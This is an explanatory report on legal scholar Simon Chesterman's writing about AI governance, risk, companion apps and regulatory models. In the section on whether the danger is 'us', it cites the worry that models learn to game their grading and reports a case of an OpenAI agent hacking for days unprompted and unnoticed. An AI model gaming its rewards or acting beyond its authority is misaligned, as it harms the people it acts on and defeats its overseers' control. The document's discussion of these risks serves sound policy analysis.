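# Simon Chesterman's public commentary on AI risk and regulation

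## Who Chesterman is and what he argued in 2021

Simon Chesterman is an Australian scholar of international law at the National University of Singapore (NUS). Since about 2020 he has written and spoken about how governments should handle artificial intelligence, in newspapers, on policy sites and in law journals. He focuses on who holds public power, under what rules, and whom people can call to account when something goes wrong. He is not an engineer, and he makes few forecasts about what the technology will do.

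That interest is older than his interest in AI. According to NUS Law's *Simon Chesterman* page, he began his career working for the UN's humanitarian office in Yugoslavia and then handled UN relations for the International Crisis Group. He was dean of the law faculty from 2012 to 2022 and is now a vice provost of the university. His earlier books covered military intervention in the name of human rights, the UN's attempts to govern collapsed states, and the growth of intelligence agencies. He also co-edited two volumes on mercenaries and private security firms. In each case he dealt with roughly the same problem of what law applies, and who answers for the result, when someone other than an ordinary government exercises a government's powers. He sees AI as another case of this problem, and he drew lessons from mercenaries when he wrote about autonomous weapons.

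### Posts and interests

Chesterman's most relevant post is Senior Director of AI Governance at AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, which he already held in 2021. It is unclear whether he still holds it. GYSS's *Simon Chesterman*, a Singapore government page for a scientists' summit, listed him under that title in August 2026, but NUS Law now lists him as AI Governance and Policy Lead at the university's own AI institute and doesn't mention AI Singapore. In either role, he works inside a system he writes about, which is relevant context for his comments on Singapore's rules. He pointed out in 2021 that Singapore's government has made attracting AI innovation an explicit goal of its regulation.

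Chesterman was principal researcher for the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence while it drafted its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The Secretary-General had set up the body in October 2023, with 38 members and a secretary, to recommend how the world should govern AI. Chesterman was not a member, and he is not on the list at the back of the report. He discloses his role as researcher in a footnote to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay for the American Journal of International Law, as he had in the working paper that preceded it.

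The report does not credit passages to individuals, but some of its language also appears in Chesterman's earlier work. The Advisory Body warned that, given the "speed, autonomy and opacity" of AI systems, a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. Those three words are the chapter headings in the first part of Chesterman's 2021 book. The body also named "uncontrollable or uncontainable" AI as a possible reason to create a new agency, and Chesterman had used the same pair of adjectives three years earlier. The overlap is not improper, but it means that when Chesterman cites the UN report he is, to some extent, citing his own work, so the report is weak as independent support for him. However, the body declined, for the time being, to recommend the international AI agency he had proposed.

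The World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance, now called the AI Global Alliance, matters less. The Forum launched it in June 2023 and counts 603 members from more than 500 organisations. The leading figures listed on the Forum's *Our Partners* page include executives from OpenAI, Meta and Google Cloud, along with Singapore's communications minister. The Forum's *Simon Chesterman* profile lists his university posts and AI Singapore but no role in the Alliance. Any role he has in it would link him to companies he wants governments to regulate, but as one of about 600 members he would have little at stake.

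His public commentary is spread across many outlets, and only some of it is available in full. He writes columns for The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily. The NUS AI Institute keeps a list of his commentary but gives only the opening lines of each piece. The list includes a piece on AI companions and one on an international agency, written with Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who did sit on the UN body. His essays for policy sites such as Just Security, where he is a guest author, are online in full. So are some interviews, including Vilnius University's *International Law Expert on AI Regulation* (2024), which came out of a conference in Lithuania. His talks and podcasts are less well documented, mostly through recordings or organisers' summaries. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists only the titles of his appearances at its Asian forums in 2022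 and 2023. The reports of AI Singapore's roundtables summarise the whole group's discussion, so they are poor evidence of any one speaker's views. He gives his reasons at length in his academic papers, most of which are free to read.

### The argument of *We, the Robots?*

*We, the Robots?* (2021), published the year before ChatGPT was released, is the fullest of these statements and the baseline for everything Chesterman has written since. It focuses on narrow AI, meaning systems that apply something like human cognition to a specific task. Chesterman called it a "non-trivial" possibility that a general AI, able to do any intellectual task a human can, might put its own priorities above ours. He thought this possibility justified some precautions but was not a sound basis for regulation in 2021.

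Chesterman used "regulation" to mean public control of a set of activities. This control could take the form of statutes, taxes, subsidies, professional accreditation or supervised self-regulation, but a public body had to back it, directly or indirectly. He wanted to prevent activities from escaping every government's effective control simply because machines had started doing them.

He traced that danger to three properties of AI systems, the first of which is speed. Divorce files in government offices, for example, were always public in principle, but hardly anyone read them because it meant going to the building and asking for a particular file. American lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity". Putting the files in a searchable database removes it without anyone breaking or changing a rule, because an employer can then find a file in seconds. Chesterman saw the same problem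 in share trading and the pricing of goods, where conduct that is harmless at human speed has different effects at machine speed. He conceded that these problems are more practical than conceptual and that other technologies also raise them. But he doubted that the usual remedy of slowing things down, as circuit-breakers do when they halt a falling stock market, would deal with all of them.

Autonomy raises a different difficulty, because much of the law assumes a human actor. Traffic law, for example, assumes a driver whom the state can license, fine or jail. Chesterman usefully divided the problem of driverless cars into civil liability, criminal law and ethics. A manufacturer or an insurer can compensate an injured pedestrian regardless of who or what was steering, but it is much harder to find someone to convict when nobody was driving.

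Opacity is another problem. Some programs are hard to understand only because they are complicated or because a company keeps the code secret, and an expert or a court order can solve that. But some machine-learning systems cannot be explained in a way a human could follow. Chesterman's example is a sentencing algorithm that produces just results across a class of offenders. Each defendant still wants to know why their own sentence is just. How a court reaches a decision matters as much as the decision, so if nobody can explain the sentence in court, it is open to challenge, and "quite rightly", he wrote.

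Chesterman also sorted the worries by the type of objection behind them, and this sorting matters more to the book's argument than the list of properties. Driverless cars chiefly raise a problem of managing risk. Weapons that pick their own targets raise a moral objection, which would stand even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Programs that decide who qualifies for a public benefit raise a problem of legitimacy, because citizens need somebody they can hold to account for the decision. Under this scheme, a single rule for everything called AI makes little sense. His chapter on new rules instead proposes risk management for things like cars, outright prohibitions, or "red lines", for what machines should not do at all, and proper process for the decisions of public authorities.

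Chesterman's 2021 book argued that existing norms, "suitably interpreted", can deal with many of the challenges of AI, and it did not call for a great deal of new law. Negligence and product liability already allocate losses to identifiable people and companies. He thought insurance was more important than scholars had recognised, because it structures incentives as well as compensating victims. Drawing on the law on outsourcing, he argued that if officials may not hand certain discretionary powers to a private contractor, they should not be allowed to hand them to an algorithm either.

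He was less receptive to the idea of making AI systems legal persons, so that the machine itself would be responsible. He argued that the idea treats very different technologies as one category and rests on the unstated assumption that they are on their way to becoming persons in the full sense. He found transparency more promising but thought regulators were already retreating from it. They were settling for explanations of adverse decisions after the event, because even programmers struggle to understand some systems. Such explanations help only people who know that an algorithm has harmed them. He wanted earlier checks, such as impact assessments and audits, as well as an ombudsperson for AI.

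Chesterman's view of how far existing law can cover AI is a lawyer's judgement, which he reached by going through doctrines one at a time. He claims that it covers "many" cases, not "most". His judgement applies best to narrow systems, where a court can identify the maker, the user and the task.

Chesterman picked out two areas where existing law needed reform. One was the use of AI as a weapon, with uncontrollable or uncontainable systems as a potentially far worse threat beyond it. The other was people's treatment of increasingly lifelike machines, which he thought might need something comparable to the laws against cruelty to animals. A larger gap is that a harmful system need not stay in one jurisdiction, and investigators may be unable to link it to any jurisdiction at all, so no state can deal with the problem alone. Chesterman drew on past cooperation between states over weapons and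 slavery to outline a hypothetical international agency. The agency takes up about eight pages of the book, although the contributor page at the popular science magazine Cosmos presents it as the book's whole case.

Chesterman openly acknowledged a problem with his argument. Regulation requires states to act together, but China and the United States, which lead AI development, are among the most wary of international institutions that might constrain them. They have the most leverage but the least interest in using it. In 2021 he explained this problem but offered little solution.

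Smaller states have their own reasons to hold back from regulating AI. Chesterman quoted a Singapore government committee that reviewed the penal code in 2018. The committee noted that no country had specific rules on criminal liability for AI systems, and worried that going first might deter the industry's top companies. He called such concerns well-founded, but countered with examples of companies that had moved faster than the law. Facebook made money from personal data while data protection law was in its infancy, and Uber built a business before there were rules to protect the people working through it.

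### The same argument for a general audience

Jongsoo Lee's *Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in the Indo-Pacific*, an October 2021 interview in the current-affairs magazine The Diplomat, shows how Chesterman presented these arguments to general readers. Lee asked about national rivalry and security, and Chesterman answered but kept returning to governance. His concerns in the region were the concentration of power in a few companies and the help that AI gives to state surveillance. When Lee asked whether governments there were using AI to watch their own people, Chesterman said it would be strange if they were not.

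He spoke sharply about China's "iron fist" with its technology companies and about American hand-wringing over Facebook, but he was more careful about Singapore. He said a new law against foreign interference had given the government extraordinary powers, and he mentioned a debate about the law's breadth and its exclusion of the courts without taking a side. His position in Singapore might have influenced that answer, though one answer in one interview is little evidence.

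Chesterman used the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), to explain why governments hesitate. Early in a technology's life, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are plain, companies and customers depend on the technology, and control has become expensive and difficult. The dilemma explains why waiting for better evidence, which sounds cautious, is also risky, but it doesn't settle whether a government should prefer to act too early or too late.

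The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. The Act regulates AI according to risk. It bans a short list of practices, places heavy duties on systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, requires disclosure for chatbots and similar systems, and leaves most other software alone. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman treats the EU as the first mover on general AI regulation.

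Chesterman's model for cooperation between states was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes such as power generation, farming and medicine, and in return they promise not to use it for weapons and let inspectors check. By the United Nations' count, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the threat of Security Council action backs up the inspections. The comparison comes easily to Chesterman, who belongs to APLN, an Asia-Pacific network of former officials and scholars that works against nuclear weapons. He told Lee that an equivalent for AI was "partly a thought experiment" but that the idea was also a serious argument. He hoped such an institution would help prevent the first true AI emergency, because otherwise governments would have to create the institution in a hurry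 to prevent the second.

The interview is cruder than the book in one respect. Chesterman told Lee that the world needs institutions, procedures and the will to apply existing rules, "rather than come up with new rules". Moments earlier, he had asked for red lines against AI that nobody can contain, which no existing law drew. These positions are consistent in the book, where existing law covers ordinary cases and new prohibitions cover a few things that nobody should build. His magazine answer leaves out that distinction, so a reader could easily conclude that he wanted no new rules at all.

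## Which AI risks he stresses, from film robots to AI companions

In 2021 Chesterman treated a machine that nobody controls as a distant possibility that called for a few precautions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by the spring of 2023 much of the AI field was publicly arguing about that possibility. Two short documents set off much of the argument. Chesterman responded to the first but does not appear to have commented directly on the second.

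### The 2023 safety debate

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers for a six-month pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Elon Musk was one of them, but few came from the leading AI companies, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

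Leaders of those companies did sign the second document, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released on 30 May. It said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning. The sentence proposed no measures, so someone could sign it and still oppose a pause. Dan Hendrycks of the Center told The New York Times that a long menu of interventions would have diluted the message.

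Chesterman discussed the March letter in *From Ethics to Law*, a draft book chapter dated May 2023. He doubted that the letter would halt any research and found it telling that no government had made the same call. Italy had banned ChatGPT, but over its handling of personal data. He also thought that stopping well short of general AI would be "an excessive response" at the time, because the technology seemed far off. He cited a warning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others that attempts to contain a general AI might provoke the threat they were meant to avert. He added that a ban in one country would achieve little without a treaty and a body to administer it.

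Only the claim that general AI is distant is a judgement of the risk itself. The other two are reasons a ban might fail, and would apply equally if the danger were close. His case against a halt therefore depended on how near general AI was, which could change. He also answered the letter only indirectly, since the signatories had asked for a temporary stop on the next generation of language models and he replied about general AI.

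In the rest of the chapter, Chesterman took the danger more seriously than that reply suggests. He reviewed how people apply the precautionary principle, the idea that serious but uncertain harms justify action before there is proof, to driverless cars, autonomous weapons and algorithms in court. He thought the only common use that was correct was for the possibility of a general AI turning on its makers, because only there are the nature and probability of the harm really unknown. If a path to general AI became clearer, he wrote, kill switches and efforts to align such a system's values with human ones should become mandatory. In *When to Regulate AI* (2023), a shorter version of the argument, he repeated that a true threat to humanity's existence could justify a ban on research, as with biological and chemical weapons.

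He came closest to commenting on the May statement in October 2023, in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. He wrote that a significant portion of AI developers "apparently believe" their work might threaten humanity's existence, but he didn't say whether they were right. He contrasted their words with the actions of companies, which were cutting or sidelining their safety teams while releasing more powerful products. He also disclosed in the article that he was an academic member of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance.

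### From the writers' strike to "us"

In his best-known image from 2023, Chesterman wrote that if there is a robot apocalypse, it is unlikely to look like a Terminator film, and that the Hollywood screenwriters' strike was a "more probable scenario". The writers were on strike at the time, partly over the threat of losing work to language models. The image comes from *I Prompt, Therefore I Am*, an essay with a draft date of 22 July 2023 that NUS issued as a law working paper that August. According to the version on the NUS AI Institute's site, the essay first appeared in The IT Society, the magazine of the Singapore Computer Society.

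He meant that a tool that writes for almost nothing threatens everyone who writes or analyses for a living, including journalists, lawyers and academics. The use of copyrighted work made the threat worse. He distinguished between reading the Harry Potter books and being inspired to write about a school for wizards, and photocopying all seven volumes and rearranging the pages. He thought generative AI was arguably closer to the photocopying, because it used artists' past work to devalue their future work. He cited the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which had closed submissions after a flood of machine-written stories, and an analysis that found more than 70,000 pirated books in one training dataset. He also worried about convincing fakes, such as a video of Ukraine's president appearing to surrender. He was not especially worried about education, because students who want to cheat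 have always found ways to do it.

The essay is good on labour and copyright but weak as an answer to the signatories of the two documents. Chesterman addressed the film version of the worry, which is the easiest to dismiss, by arguing that language models do not "understand" what they write and that the technology suggests no path to sentience. But a system can escape its operators' control without being sentient, as a computer virus can.

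*The Tragedy of AI Governance* compares AI with nuclear weapons. States negotiated the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt. AI posed no such threat in October 2023, Chesterman wrote, and there was "no comparably visceral evidence of its destructive power". He acknowledged that fears about AI might be overblown. He also thought that most states could not yet build autonomous weapons or a superintelligence that might threaten humanity, but that this would soon change, at least for the weapons.

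*Saving artificial intelligence from humanity*, a short column for The Straits Times in March 2024, ended with the claim that "the real danger is not AI, but us". Chesterman began with misuse, from bias to interference in elections, and put job losses and AI "escaping our control" among longer-term concerns. This was a change from eight months earlier, when he had presented job losses as the vivid present threat. He also included "missed uses", his term for the harm of failing to use AI where it would help. He conceded that AI might one day operate independently of human norms and institutions, but thought that governance "for the moment" should focus on the people who develop, deploy and use it.

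In Chesterman's later work, the risk of missed uses is mostly a concern about poorer countries, though it may sound like an argument for the industry because it treats caution as having a downside. *Silicon Sovereigns*, from January 2026, cites the 750 million people without stable electricity and observes that many in developing countries worry more about being left behind than about misuse. It also compares the doomsayers, in whose story everyone loses, with the enthusiasts, in whose story everyone wins. Neither story helps much with the question he cares about, which is who gains and who loses.

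In August 2025, he gave an interview to APIEx (2025), which was about to host him at a symposium on expert witnesses. He said that fears of AI wax and wane, but he objected to how companies had released their products. A university that built something able to imitate legal or medical advice would have needed approval from ethics panels and review boards before releasing it, while companies released theirs without such checks, making users "almost akin to lab rats". For expert witnesses, he thought the decline of expertise was a bigger long-term problem than invented facts, because if firms stop training juniors when AI is cheaper, there will be fewer experts later to notice its mistakes.

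### AI companions

Chesterman's most detailed discussion of a single risk is his Straits Times column of 9 June 2026, *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*. AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. He opened with Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, on what AI does to the worth of the human person, and argued that regulators now face the same question.

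He took his figures from two surveys. Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children and media, found in 2025 that 72 per cent of US teenagers had used AI companions, and 52 per cent did so at least a few times a month. In Singapore, the Institute of Policy Studies found that 64 per cent of people aged 21 and above had used AI chatbots of any kind. Twelve per cent had used them for casual conversation and 10 per cent for emotional support or help with mental health, including 16 per cent of those aged 21 to 35. These figures don't show how many people came to harm, and Chesterman said that evidence on dedicated companion apps in Singapore was limited. He wanted action "before the evidence arrives too late", which applies the Collingridge dilemma to a new product. Singapore's health ministry had already told Parliament that it was no longer practical to track the use of chatbots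 for counselling.

The legal argument is the most original part of the column. Data protection law covers what personal data a company collects, whether the person agreed, how long the company keeps it and who else sees it. But a chatbot can infer that a user is lonely from her tone, her hesitations and the subjects she returns to, even if she never says so. A company could obey the rules on collection and still know something about her that she never chose to disclose. Chesterman wants the law to cover whether the company drew a sensitive inference, whether it needed to, and whether it used the result to shape her behaviour. He calls this "inference protection".

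The version on the NUS AI Institute's site calls his six principles "relationship rules". A hypothetical app called Buddy can illustrate what they would require. Its maker advertises it as a homework helper, but it remembers everything users tell it, and when they log in, it says it missed them. One user, a 14-year-old girl who has never said she is unhappy, has started writing to it at two in the morning.

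Under the first principle, regulators would judge a product by what it does and separate ordinary tools from systems that invite emotional reliance. Buddy would count as a companion however it was advertised. Under the second principle, which covers inferences, the maker would have to identify that Buddy guesses at users' mental health, justify the need for those guesses, be open about them, limit how long it keeps them and give users some control. The maker would struggle to justify using a guess to pick the best moment to sell her a subscription.

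The third principle gives children special protection. Buddy would need age checks that respect privacy, a limited memory by default, restrictions on sexual conversation and a clear route to help when a child mentions self-harm. The fourth places the burden on Buddy's maker, which could not shift it to the girl's parents by giving them a page of settings. The fifth requires openness about both the technology and the relationship, so the girl should know that Buddy is a machine and whether its maker designed it to support her or to keep her typing. Finally, regulators should not treat companions as an AI issue alone. Buddy would also have to satisfy consumer protection and online safety law, and its maker would face audits, some of them compulsory.

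The second and third principles also conflict in Buddy's case. To get help to a child who never mentions self-harm, the app must first infer that she is at risk. That inference is highly sensitive, and a short memory makes the pattern harder to spot. A necessity test could allow for this, but Chesterman does not work through the case. He recognises a similar conflict over age checks. Australia requires certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, with penalties of almost A$50 million, and the law soon led to a debate about the data that platforms would collect to enforce it.

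Tools and companions may be harder to tell apart than the example suggests. The Singapore survey covered chatbots in general, so some people who wanted emotional support may well have got it from the same general-purpose product they use to summarise documents. Anyone applying a test based on function would have to classify individual conversations as well as products.

### "No longer speculative"

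Four weeks later Chesterman took a much graver tone. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), published in The Straits Times on 6 July, he and Wendy Hall wrote that the risks "are no longer speculative". They listed:

- the rise of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions
- emerging cyber capabilities
- recent revelations of security vulnerabilities in systems worldwide
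- growing evidence of disruption in the labour market
- a widening gap between the countries that shape AI and those it merely shapes.

The change since October 2023 is real but narrower than the phrase suggests. The column gives no figures or named incidents for any item on its list. Agentic AI and cyber capabilities could do damage, while the gap between countries is an injustice that would exist even if every system worked perfectly. None of this is the "visceral" evidence that Chesterman had found missing three years earlier, and the column still places the first AI crisis in the future. It doesn't mention a machine escaping human control, although it allows for a crisis "we have not yet imagined". Chesterman wrote the column with Hall to argue for an international agency, so Hall and the occasion may have influenced the wording.

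Chesterman does not appear to have made a public statement on AI risk since then. The NUS AI Institute's list of his commentary still ended with the July column on 3 August. Meanwhile, the question from March 2023 has come up again, this time from inside the AI companies. John Palfrey's *Holding up more voices in this big week* (2026) reports that on 12 September leaders of three of the biggest AI firms seemed to agree that it was time to moderate the pace of development. Four days later, Just Security published Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), in which the two international lawyers call for urgent legal work in response. Chesterman rejected a halt in 2023 because he thought general AI was too far off, and he does not appear to have said whether he still thinks so.

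### Is the danger "us"?

People who worry most about losing control of AI would say the slogan misplaces the danger. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned of an AI takeover. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If so, a well-meaning company could obey every rule against misuse and still build a system that works against the company.

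A case from the summer of 2026 gives this some support. Citing Reuters, Roy Ka-Wei Lee and Brian Lim described in The Straits Times' *A 'human in the loop' isn't enough* (2026) how an OpenAI agent went on a hacking spree for days without being told to and without company officials noticing. Yet the remedies Lee and Lim proposed were all tasks for people, such as limiting what an agent may do, watching for breaches and training staff to step in.

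Chesterman's slogan makes most sense as a claim about whom the law should address. A court cannot fine a model, and he argued in *From Ethics to Law* that humans and companies must stay accountable for what they do through machines. The slogan is much weaker as a claim about where harm comes from, because the hacking agent did something that no person had chosen. He concedes to Christiano's side that some systems may be uncontrollable, that governments should prohibit those, and that precaution is the right approach to a general AI. He would make safeguards mandatory once the path to general AI becomes clear, but he has never said what would count as clear, so it is hard to tell when that condition would be met.

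Others make the opposite criticism. Two weeks before the extinction statement, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2023) argued in *No need to wait for the future* that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm AI is already doing. The two Oxford researchers pointed to recruitment software that favours men because it has learned from a male-dominated industry, misinformation that is cheap to produce, and data centres that use large amounts of water and energy. They also denied that AI was on course to surpass human intelligence.

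Most of the harms Wachter and Mittelstadt list also appear in Chesterman's work. He wrote about bias and fakes from the start, and by 2025 he was telling APIEx that AI's environmental impact had become more prominent. He disagrees with them about the future, since he never treated loss of control as science fiction dressed up as science, even when he was joking about the Terminator. They offered no evidence that attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other, and Chesterman is a small counterexample, having written about companion apps one month and global crises the next. Their denial about where the technology was heading has also held up much less well than their list of harms. The weakness they identified is still a fair warning for him, though, because he specifies which company would owe what to whom in his column on companions, but supports his "no longer speculative"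 claim with a list of trends and names nobody in particular to hold responsible.

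## Why he thinks governments regulate too little, and which rules he favours

In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an October 2023 article for Just Security, Chesterman explained why he thinks most governments are unwilling to impose duties on companies. He noted that companies, states and international bodies had published many principles for AI since about 2016, and that UNESCO's member states had unanimously adopted a recommendation on AI ethics, yet companies were releasing more powerful products ever faster. He blamed a shift of power from public to private hands, states' fear of driving innovation elsewhere, and the failure of global processes for dealing with shared problems.

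### Three causes of weak regulation

Chesterman mostly uses figures to argue that AI development has shifted into private hands. In 2014, academic institutions released most machine-learning models. By 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Private investment in AI was eighteen times higher in 2022 than in 2013. The US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, and Google spent that much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Researchers went where the funding was. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs were going into industry when he wrote, up from about 20 per cent two decades earlier.

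He thought this meant that discoveries became products sooner, with less time for anyone to check them, and that companies increasingly chose what to build based on profit. His example was OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit free of any "need to generate financial return" and announced a capped-profit model just over three years later.

These figures show who builds AI, but they don't show that governments cannot control it. Companies also develop most medicines and build nearly all airliners, but regulators keep both off the market until satisfied that they are safe. The move to industry therefore can't explain weak regulation by itself, and states must also be choosing not to use powers they have.

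Chesterman thought governments were regulating AI too little. Most states, he wrote, worry more about regulating too much than too little, with the EU and, occasionally, China as exceptions. He called this rational for small jurisdictions, which have to live with rules that others make. The fear has some basis, since US researchers fell behind those abroad after the United States limited stem cell research in 2001, as Chesterman recalled in *When to Regulate AI*. The Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* describes the same reluctance to regulate among policymakers, and notes that coverage of the 2025 AI summit in Paris focused on the investment France had secured.

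The fear is less convincing as a reason for a large country to do nothing. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (2026) disputes the claim that America should not regulate AI until China does. He points out that nobody would say this about pollution from power plants, because the harm and the benefit of reducing it are both at home. By the same reasoning, a biased hiring tool is worth regulating whatever China does, while a dangerous general AI built abroad is a harder case. Sunstein's argument concerns rival countries, and companies might still leave if America regulates. But a company that moves its engineers abroad usually still wants to sell to customers in the country it left, which gives a large market leverage over it that Singapore lacks.

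Chesterman compared the third cause, failed global cooperation, to climate change. AI also crosses borders, so each state can blame the others for its own inaction.

He concluded that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and those with the most interest have the least leverage. AI companies often ask for regulation, which seems to contradict this. In 2023 he answered that the largest ones hoped, at least in part, for friendly rules that would raise their competitors' costs. When Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a "simple framework" for advanced AI in July 2026, Chesterman and Hall replied that the proposal was "not nothing" but that companies should not set the terms. This reasoning is hard to disprove, since he can attribute both a company's opposition to rules and its support for them to self-interest. A better test is whether companies accept rules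 that burden them. Chesterman and Hall wrote that many leading companies resist meaningful constraints, outside scrutiny and liability for harm, but they didn't name the companies or give examples.

### When to act, and what for

Chesterman thinks the real question with an emerging technology is when to regulate it, and he has used the Collingridge dilemma to discuss this for years. His fullest popular treatment is *Why, When, and How to Regulate AI* (Chesterman, 2025), which the journal Comparative Studies published in February 2025 and the Chinese news outlet Caixin then ran as a weekend long read. Much of the text is older, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2025. It describes the EU AI Act, by then in force, as a draft "still being debated", and it repeats his 2023 reply to the open letter on a pause.

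One of his examples shows why early prediction is difficult. In 1906 a British Royal Commission studied the risks of the motor car and decided that the chief one was dust. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, a harm the commission missed despite looking early. Collingridge advised worrying less about prediction and keeping decisions flexible or reversible. Chesterman saw promise in this but also the obvious difficulty that a government may act only after the harm is done.

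He was harder on governments that wait. The polite name for this is "masterly inactivity", a phrase from nineteenth-century British policy on Afghanistan, where, he noted, British involvement ended in humiliating defeat. The law still develops while governments wait, because judges have to decide the cases that reach them, on matters such as sentencing algorithms and contracts between computer programs. But judges act only after something has gone wrong, and the resulting rules depend partly on which disputes happen to reach court. He accepted that inactivity could be useful if officials used the time to watch the market and prepare. One way to do so is a regulatory "sandbox", in which a company tests a product on real customers under supervision and with fewer rules. Britain pioneered the idea for financial technology in 2016.

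This advice is more helpful on what governments should do while they wait than on when they should act. The only event Chesterman names that should prompt a government to act is the emergence of a clearer path to general AI.

Chesterman wants new rules mainly for human control of AI and transparency. Most of the ethical principles that organisations have published for AI since 2018 cover these two themes and the same four others: safety, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. He thinks existing law already largely deals with those four.

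Australia's "Robodebt" system wrongly issued about 470,000 debts, according to the introduction to Chesterman's interview with APIEx. Chesterman disagreed with people who responded to such failures by calling for a ban on government algorithms. He thought a ban would cover even ordinary arithmetic and fail to address the real fault, which is that officials abdicate responsibility. He preferred something closer to New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, which two dozen agencies signed. Its duties change from optional to mandatory as the likely harm to people grows, and they include providing a way to appeal and explaining plainly what humans did in the decision. He still considered the charter insufficient because it did not guarantee the political accountability he had called for in his 2021 book.

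### Four ways to write the rules

In the Just Security article, Chesterman claimed that most laws can govern most uses of AI "most of the time", a stronger claim than the "many" in his 2021 book. He described four ways to fill the gaps, and the example of Buddy, a hypothetical companion app, shows how differently they work.

The EU first approached AI through data protection law, with a directive in 1995 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. This suited the early worry that AI would misuse personal data or profile people unfairly. Data protection law would cover the conversations Buddy stores, but would less easily cover its guesses about users, the gap that Chesterman wanted inference protection to fill. It also does little to regulate systems that use no personal data, such as a program that trades shares.

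Sectoral rules address a particular harm in the sector where it occurs. Chesterman thought this approach the most likely to gain traction, and cited new laws on driverless cars, financial technology and medical devices. The regulators already know their field, and a mistake in one sector doesn't spread to the rest. But Buddy is part homework helper and part confidant, so the education and health regulators could each reasonably leave it to the other.

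An omnibus law such as the EU AI Act avoids that gap by covering AI in general, but this requires a very wide definition. The 2023 draft covered machines that work with some autonomy and produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence their surroundings, which includes both navigation apps and sentencing tools. The law's effect then depends almost entirely on how lawmakers sort systems by risk, which they have to do before they have seen the next product.

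The last route is to regulate hardware. Inspectors can count chips but not programs, and a government could license large computing facilities much as it licenses laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Chesterman noted that the most prominent use of this idea so far was American export controls, which aim to keep advanced chips from China. Hardware rules would do nothing about Buddy, whose maker probably rents a model from someone else. They make most sense for frontier AI, because few companies can afford to train it. However, any threshold measured in chips goes out of date as programmers learn to do more with fewer.

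Chesterman predicts that the sectoral route is the most likely to gain traction, but he doesn't endorse one route over the others. He doesn't need to, because they address different risks. Sectoral law suits the ordinary risks that he wants regulators to manage. A red line against systems that nobody can contain would need a general law, and probably some control of hardware to enforce it.

### Brussels hesitates, Singapore waits

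Chesterman has treated the EU AI Act with interest and some distance. In the long read, he called it one of the most ambitious attempts to regulate AI and relayed the complaint that its key terms were vague. It was unclear, for instance, whether its ban on "manipulative" systems covered social media feeds. He attributed to "optimists" the hope that other countries would copy the Act as they had copied the GDPR, a pattern called the "Brussels effect". In *Silicon Sovereigns* (January 2026), he described this as something EU enthusiasts "had long hoped" for. He wrote that the main result of America's retreat, and of European and Chinese attempts to fill the gap, had been to slow serious governance and give technology companies more leverage.

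That may be too pessimistic about other countries copying the EU, since South Korea has also passed a single law that focuses on high-risk AI. But he was right that support for strict rules was weakening. In August 2025 he told APIEx that several countries seemed to have "buyer's remorse", because they feared that strict rules would hold back growth or send innovators elsewhere. Eleven months later the EU amended its own Act. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

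The delay fits his account of hesitant states, and it worsens the Collingridge dilemma, because employers and banks will have built more of their work around these systems by the time the duties apply. There is also a case for the delay, since a duty that companies don't yet know how to meet mostly produces paperwork. Starting in December 2026, the same amendment bans apps that make fake nude images of people. The EU thus drew a new red line while postponing the more expensive work of managing risk, which suggests that governments find it easier to ban a few uses of AI than to supervise many. Chesterman does not appear to have commented on the amendment.

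Singapore chose lighter regulation from the start. According to Manoj Harjani's *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), the country has no law specifically on AI and relies on existing statutes and voluntary guidance. Its government also offers AI Verify, a toolkit companies can voluntarily use to test their systems against 11 principles. In January 2026 its media regulator added a governance framework for AI agents, which Asia Times calls the first in the world.

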